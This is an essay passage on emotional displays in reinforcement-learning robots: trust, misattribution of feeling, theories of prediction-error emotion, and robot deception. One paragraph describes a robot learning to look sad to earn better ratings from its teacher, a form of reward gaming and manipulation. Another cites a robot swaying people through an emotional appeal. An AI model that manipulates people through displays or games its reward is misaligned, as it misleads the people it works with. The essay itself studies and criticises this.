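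With a learning robot, one such session would soon be out of date, because the policy can improve while the owner's idea of it stays the same. Lee and See report that when a system is unreliable at first, people trust and use it less even after it improves. A robot that learns by trial and error nearly always starts out unreliable, and large early errors would make it look most distressed while its owner was forming her first impression. She may also come to doubt herself, since *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes earlier research in which an incompetent robot lowered people's trust in their own teaching ability as well as in the robot.

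Over-trust can build up slowly in the same home. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* treats the person who has grown confident after many routine handovers as the most important case, and one that single-session studies cannot detect. The owner would therefore need to repeat the test from time to time, on trips where she already knows the best route.

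## What the displays lead people to believe about the robot's inner state

Someone who lives with a robot for months will form beliefs about how well it works, and also about what it notices, wants and perhaps feels. An emotional display encourages these beliefs about its inner state, because a word like "fear" implies seeing something as a threat, wanting to get away from it and feeling bad. The number behind the robot's expression, such as a temporal difference error, describes only a single learning update.

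### One number, four emotion words

Joy usually means that something good has happened, but a positive error means only that an outcome was better than the robot estimated. The outcome may still be bad. A robot that estimated −8 for a trip and gets −5 has an error of +3, so it smiles despite the loss. Broekens accepts this and thinks people's emotions work the same way. Someone who loses half of their million is miserable and someone who wins their first half million is delighted, although both end up with the same amount.

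People are also glad about something in particular, but the error doesn't show what produced it. With γ at 0.9, all three of these steps have an error of 2:

| What happened | Reward | Best next estimate | Old estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot got a reward it had not predicted | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| It got closer to a large reward | −1 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| A penalty it had predicted did not come | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

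A person might call these delight, eagerness and relief, but the robot would smile in the same way each time.

A display of distress suggests suffering and a need for help. Broekens explains an infant's sad expression as a signal that the infant needs its parents. But a robot's negative error lowers one estimate, and after that update the robot may need no help. In the colours experiment, one of NAO's phrases for distress was "Let's pretend that did not happen", although the robot had just changed its estimate in response to what happened.

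A robot that simulates the future comes closer to what people mean by fear, but only in some respects.

| What "fear" suggests | A robot with value estimates only | A robot that simulates the future |
|---|---|---|
| The fear is about a particular event | No | Yes, the worst state in its simulation |
| The event is possible but not certain | No | Yes, and the robot has a probability for it |
| The event would do harm | Only in the sense of low reward | Only in the sense of less reward than estimated |
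| The robot wants to avoid the event | Only if it rates another action higher | Only if it rates another action higher |
| The fear feels bad | No | No |

The same is true of hope. Simulation gives the robot a particular event and its probability, but the robot "wants" the event only in the sense that it tends to take the action with the highest estimate.

An owner could easily misjudge what the robot wants to avoid. The robot with the full glass showed fear of a spill, but its estimate of 4 already took the spill into account. If the owner takes the glass away to help and the trip ends without a reward, the error is 0 − 4 = −4, and the robot shows distress. NAO could not avoid anything. It could say "This is a bit scary for me", but it always went on to ask for another colour.

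A robot that looks further ahead can consider more events and better estimate how likely they are, but this doesn't give it a racing heart or a sense of dread.

### Misreading, over-reading and attributing feeling

People can mistake what a display is about, for example by taking a frown as a reaction to their feedback. They can credit the robot with plans or understanding it doesn't have. They can also believe that the robot feels the emotion it displays. A person can make one of these mistakes without the others. For example, an owner may know that a frown means "worse than estimated" and still feel sorry for the robot.

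The clearest evidence of misreading comes from the iCub experiments, where people took the robot's facial expressions for a reaction to their feedback and responded to its hesitation as if it were a mistake. *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots* reports that Reachy Mini's expressions affected how warm and sociable people found it even when they did not identify the intended emotion. High warmth ratings therefore don't show that people understood a display. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens state that people perceived NAO's expressions as intended, but they describe no measure of which emotion people saw or what they thought it was about.

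People read too much into robots even without a display, as when someone thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into quadrants. How people instruct a robot may also affect what they believe about its inner state. At Expo 2025 in Osaka, Fujii and colleagues asked visitors to describe situations to Nikola, the android child, and a language model chose an expression to match. Some people named an emotion or physical state, such as being happy after winning the lottery. Others described only an event, such as being about to be late for school, so the robot seemed to work out the emotion for itself. The researchers analysed the ratings of 327 people whose conversations had gone smoothly.

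| Rating, from 1 to 4 | Described only events (200 people) | Named an emotion or state at least once (127 people) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot responded appropriately | 3.69 | 3.54 | 0.047 |
| It expressed emotions towards me | 3.60 | 3.45 | 0.026 |
| It empathised with my feelings | 3.40 | 3.28 | 0.147 |

Fujii and colleagues suggest that people who give less information have to fill in the robot's reasons themselves, and so see it as more capable of thinking and acting. The effect is small at best. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for three tests. People also chose their own wording, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result for empathy, the item closest to feeling, was not significant.

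People who credited Nikola with working out the emotion were also partly right, because the language model had done so. A robot that learns from rewards doesn't work out an emotion when it smiles. If the effect carries over to teaching, a person who says "that's better" may be quicker to see understanding in the smile that follows than one who says "take the hallway". Researchers could test this guess by assigning people to give one kind of instruction or the other.

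The evidence that displays lead people to attribute feelings is stronger. *EmoACT* (2025) describes a robot whose emotions are based on a sociological theory of how people respond to events, not on a learning process. The researchers compared a basic version with two emotional versions, one of which showed its emotions more often. The more expressive version scored significantly higher than the basic one on three of four questions about its capacity to experience things such as pain, pleasure and joy. The less expressive version scored below the basic one. The expressive iCub also received higher ratings for pleasure and joy.

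If the frequency of displays matters this much, a robot that shows its prediction errors will seem most capable of feeling at the start of learning, when it knows least and makes the most errors. It will seem to lose its feelings as it becomes competent. The size of error that the designer chooses to trigger a display would matter too. People would probably see a robot that reacts to tiny errors, like Furhat, as more sentient than one that ignores them, like NAO, even if both were learning in the same way.

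People who agree on a questionnaire that a robot can feel joy may not literally believe it, but a robot's claim to have feelings can still influence what people do. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) discusses an experiment in which a NAO robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. In one condition, it said that its computer vision system had counted them. In another, it said, "it would make me happy if you used my guess". The emotional appeal had significantly more influence.

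### Are prediction errors emotions?

Broekens's theory makes it harder to say whether someone who attributes fear to a learning robot is mistaken. He holds that all emotions are manifestations of temporal difference errors, and a learning robot has such errors. Yet he also writes that emotion labels should not be taken literally, and that learning machines simulate emotions without feeling anything, just as a weather simulation doesn't create rain. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens likewise stress that robots feel nothing "in the sense that biological agents do".

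The comparison with weather is not quite right, because a learning robot really does compute prediction errors, whereas a weather simulation contains no water. If an emotion were only a prediction error, the robot would have emotions. Broekens can avoid this conclusion only if emotions need something else as well, which his 2018 definition includes. He describes emotions as "valenced experiences", meaning good or bad experiences, that are grounded in bodily sensations. His position is then consistent, but it makes the error only one part of an emotion.

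Later definitions require less. Broekens and Chetouani replace "experience" with "reaction". Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens write of "appraisals" grounded in "primary reinforcers", which are things an individual finds rewarding or punishing without having to learn to. A robot could arguably meet the last definition, since it doesn't have to learn that its designer's reward counts as good. Whether a robot can have an emotion therefore depends on the definition, although none of these papers claims that robots feel anything.

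Broekens proposes that any evolved species that can learn from delayed rewards must have a rudimentary form of emotion, because it has to assess prediction errors. Anyone who accepts this for ravens needs a reason not to accept it for robots. Broekens's reason is that machines cannot experience anything, "at least at this point". That may well be true, but it is a claim about consciousness and does not follow from his theory of prediction errors.

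Appraisal theorists raise a different objection, that one number is not enough to distinguish anger, guilt and sadness. Broekens replies that most appraisals have a counterpart in reinforcement learning. The error corresponds to whether an event helps or hinders a goal, and a model of the world provides the likelihood of future events. He makes an exception for appraisals of responsibility and social norms, and leaves anger and guilt largely to future work. His reply supports the idea that the error determines an emotion's strength and whether it is positive or negative, but he also concedes that something else determines which emotion it is.

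Besides surprise, Broekens excludes rage and sexual drive from what he calls emotions proper. Critics could say his theory covers all emotions partly because he leaves out those that don't fit. He argues that without a strict definition nobody can decide whether fish or reptiles have emotions. That is a fair reason to propose one, but under his definition, the claim that *all* emotions are manifestations of prediction errors is partly true by definition.

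Constructionist theories of emotion, of which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett is a leading proponent, hold that fear has no mechanism of its own. People construct it by using learned concepts to make sense of their bodily feelings and situation, so the same racing heart may be fear on a cliff and excitement at a concert. If so, it would be wrong to call a robot's anticipated error of −0.9 fear, because the robot has neither the bodily feelings nor the concept. Constructionists also doubt that a face reliably reveals a particular emotion, and can cite the experiments in which people read the same face differently in different situations.

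Broekens partly agrees. He writes that language probably influences how adults classify and think about their emotions, so he thinks researchers should study the basis of emotion in children and animals instead. In his view, the expression of joy and sadness through face, voice and body is universal, even across mammal species. A constructionist could accept that a crying baby feels bad and still deny that it feels a distinct emotion such as fear. The two sides are closest on joy and distress, which in Broekens's theory are little more than good and bad reactions to an event.

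The evidence does not settle the dispute. Simulations reproduce general patterns, such as joy that fades with repetition, but many other signals that shrink with practice would do the same. Broekens says comparing the theory's predictions with measured emotional intensity is still future work.

A designer can use prediction errors without deciding whether the constructionist objection is right, as long as people draw correct conclusions from the display. But the objection is a reason to prefer a simpler display. A face that ranges from pleased to displeased implies less about the robot's inner state than one that shows four named emotions.

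### When a display deceives

If a robot feels nothing, a display that makes people think it does may be deceptive. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) reviews competing definitions of deception. According to Matthias, a robot deceives people when it suggests a mental or emotional capability it lacks. Sorell and Draper call it deception only if the design makes people believe the robot is a real human or animal. NAO's "This is a bit scary for me" is deceptive by Matthias's definition but not by Sorell and Draper's, since nobody would mistake NAO for a child.

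Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that deception does not have to be intentional, so a person who believes that a robot cares about them has been deceived even if nobody meant them to believe it. Under a principle that British researchers drafted in 2010, designers should not give robots a deceptive appearance that exploits vulnerable users, and people should be able to tell that a robot is a machine. This would allow a frown that helps a teacher correct a wrong estimate, but not one that gets a lonely owner to pay for an upgrade.

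Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception. They could occur in the drinks robot like this:

- **External state deception** misrepresents the world. The robot reports that the fridge is empty when it is full.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests an inner state that the robot does not have. It looks frightened, and its owner believes that it feels fear.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a state or capacity that the robot does have. The manufacturer switches off the robot's distress so that it looks competent while its errors are still large.

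Danaher argues that superficial state deception is best not regarded as deception. He relies on "ethical behaviourism", the view that consistent outward behaviour is enough reason to treat a robot as if it had the corresponding inner state. Even by this standard, NAO's fear is doubtful, because the robot says it is scared and then carries on as before. Danaher considers hidden state deception more serious and calls it a form of betrayal. It is probably also the most harmful kind for a teacher, who might stop teaching a robot that has not finished learning.

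Broekens and Chetouani require the robot's emotions to come from its rewards or value estimates. This suggests a defence of emotional displays, which is that a display gives people information if it depends on a real internal variable. But a frown can suggest both that the result was worse than the robot estimated and that the robot is suffering. Basing the frown on the prediction error makes it accurate about the result but does not show that the robot is suffering.

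Designers can sometimes have a robot convey the same information without claiming to feel anything. NAO's English phrases for fear were "This is a bit scary for me", "O no, it will go wrong again" and "Oh no, it will go wrong". The software picked one at random, so the same prediction could be expressed as a feeling or as a forecast. The last phrase gives the teacher all the information she can use. The word "again" in the second phrase suggests that the robot remembers an earlier failure, but the software did not choose it for that reason.

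A display based on prediction errors may also stop being informative if the robot can choose its own expressions. Suppose a teacher rates a mistake −1 when the robot looks neutral and −0.2 when it looks sad. If the robot treats her ratings as reward, it will learn to look sad after every mistake, however small its prediction error. Its expression then depends on what earns the best rating, even though nobody programmed it to manipulate her. Designers can prevent this by computing the expression directly from the error instead of letting the robot's policy choose it.

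*How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) questions whether technological illusions are deception and compares them to magic and performance. Someone at a magic show knows there is a trick and can enjoy it anyway. An owner could enjoy her robot's display of fear in the same way if she knew it was an act. But the owner of a learning robot is supposed to believe part of the act, so she has to know which part is true. Explaining this once would not be enough for a person with dementia, who may forget it.

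Sætra (2021) argues in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* that people should judge robot deception by its effects on those who experience it, including long-term effects on trust between people. A robot that displays sadness may do its owner no harm, but children who grow up with machines that look sad whenever a reward is smaller than predicted might learn to take sad faces less seriously. This is speculative, and the studies of learning robots, most of which lasted a single session, could not have detected such an effect.

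### Faces that follow the conversation

When a robot's expressions are based on a conversation, they can't be defended as giving people information about its learning. In *Real-time emotion generation in human-robot dialogue using large language models*, Mishra, Verdonschot and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to choose facial expressions for a Furhat robot. The language model received the last two turns of the conversation, but no rewards, value estimates or prediction errors, and returned a number for happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise or a neutral expression.

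Each person played three games in which they talked with the robot while sorting pictures from least to most positive. In one, the robot showed the expression the model had chosen. In another, it showed a happy face when the model had chosen a negative emotion and a sad face when the model had chosen a positive one. In the third, its expression did not change. Of the 43 people in the analysis, 23 liked the game with matching expressions best, 15 preferred the one with no expressions, 3 preferred the one with mismatched expressions, and 2 could not decide.

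People also sorted the pictures better when the robot showed the matching expressions, and they rated it higher for "emotion perception". This rating averaged responses to four statements, including "The robot felt emotions" and "The robot understood what *it* was talking about". Mishra and colleagues do not report the statements separately, so a higher score could mean that people attributed more feeling to the robot, more understanding or both. Their analysis also treats the 516 answers on this scale as independent, although each person gave 12 of them, so the p-values are not reliable.

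The experiment shows that an expression can seem right without revealing anything about learning. If the drinks robot used this method and its owner said, "Great, you found the fridge!", it would probably look happy whether it had just discovered the fridge or had known about it for a month. It might look happy even when its prediction error was negative.

Nikola's expressions also came from a language model. In one introductory example, the robot talked about getting a lot of pocket money and then learning that a friend had got even more. Fujii and colleagues suggest that people might see more empathy in the robot if it told them it had been through a similar experience and how it had felt. That might work, but it would be deceptive by Matthias's definition, and no internal variable would make the claim true.

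*Invisible Strings* (2026), which applies principles of puppetry to robots, recommends that designers choose which emotional state people should see and display it consistently. One of its examples is a robot whose movements observers may not understand while it calibrates itself. A consistent display could prevent a misunderstanding, even though the robot might have no prediction error to show. For a learning robot, the designer would also have to make the displayed emotion change when the robot's estimates did.

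The robot's prediction error could determine whether it expressed pleasure or displeasure. A language model could then put this into words that suit the situation, such as "I estimated that this would go better," without changing the message.

### A test of faithfulness

A display is faithful if it changes with the learner's state and people's beliefs change with the display. To test this, researchers would have to change the robot's estimates while keeping its behaviour the same. Suppose the drinks robot has a learning rate of 0.5 and can choose between the fridge and a cupboard that it rates at −1. The researchers give it one of three estimates for the fridge. In each case, it goes to the fridge and receives a reward of 5, which ends the trip.

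| Estimate beforehand | Error | Display | Estimate afterwards | Action it will rate highest next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | Joy | 2.5 | Fridge |
| 5 | 0 | Neutral | 5 | Fridge |
| 8 | −3 | Distress | 6.5 | Fridge |

The robot makes the same movements each time, so researchers could use one recording and change only the display. They could first check the software without observers, by changing the estimate and seeing whether the expression changed. Mishra and colleagues' method would fail this check. Their language model never received the estimates, and they had set it to give consistent answers, so the same conversation should produce the same expression whatever the estimate.

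Each observer would then watch one version and answer three questions:

- **Was the result better than the robot had estimated, worse, or about the same?** The right answer depends on the version, so this question would reveal misreading.
- **Which place does the robot now rate higher?** The right answer is always the fridge. People who thought the distressed robot wanted to avoid the fridge would get this wrong, which would be over-reading.
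- **Does the robot feel bad?** If more people said yes when the robot looked distressed, the display would be leading them to attribute feeling.

For the first question, researchers could measure how far people's beliefs followed the robot's state:

Shift = share who answer "worse" when the estimate was 8 − share who answer "worse" when it was 0

Without a display, everyone would see the same recording, so any shift in their answers about the robot's estimate should be due to chance. If the display raised that shift to 70 percentage points and left the answers to the other two questions unchanged, people would have learned about the estimate without attributing avoidance or suffering to the robot. If only the answers about feeling bad changed, the display would have given people a false impression of the robot's feelings and taught them nothing about its estimate.

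The mismatched expressions in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues are the closest precedent, although the researchers changed only the robot's face, not its internal state. People found the robot less human-like when its face did not fit the conversation. A faithful display could have the same problem, because the robot that had estimated 8 would be frowning while holding the drink it went to get. People would probably find this odd and rate the robot low. A designer who relied on those ratings might remove the frown, which is the only visible sign that the robot's estimate was too high.
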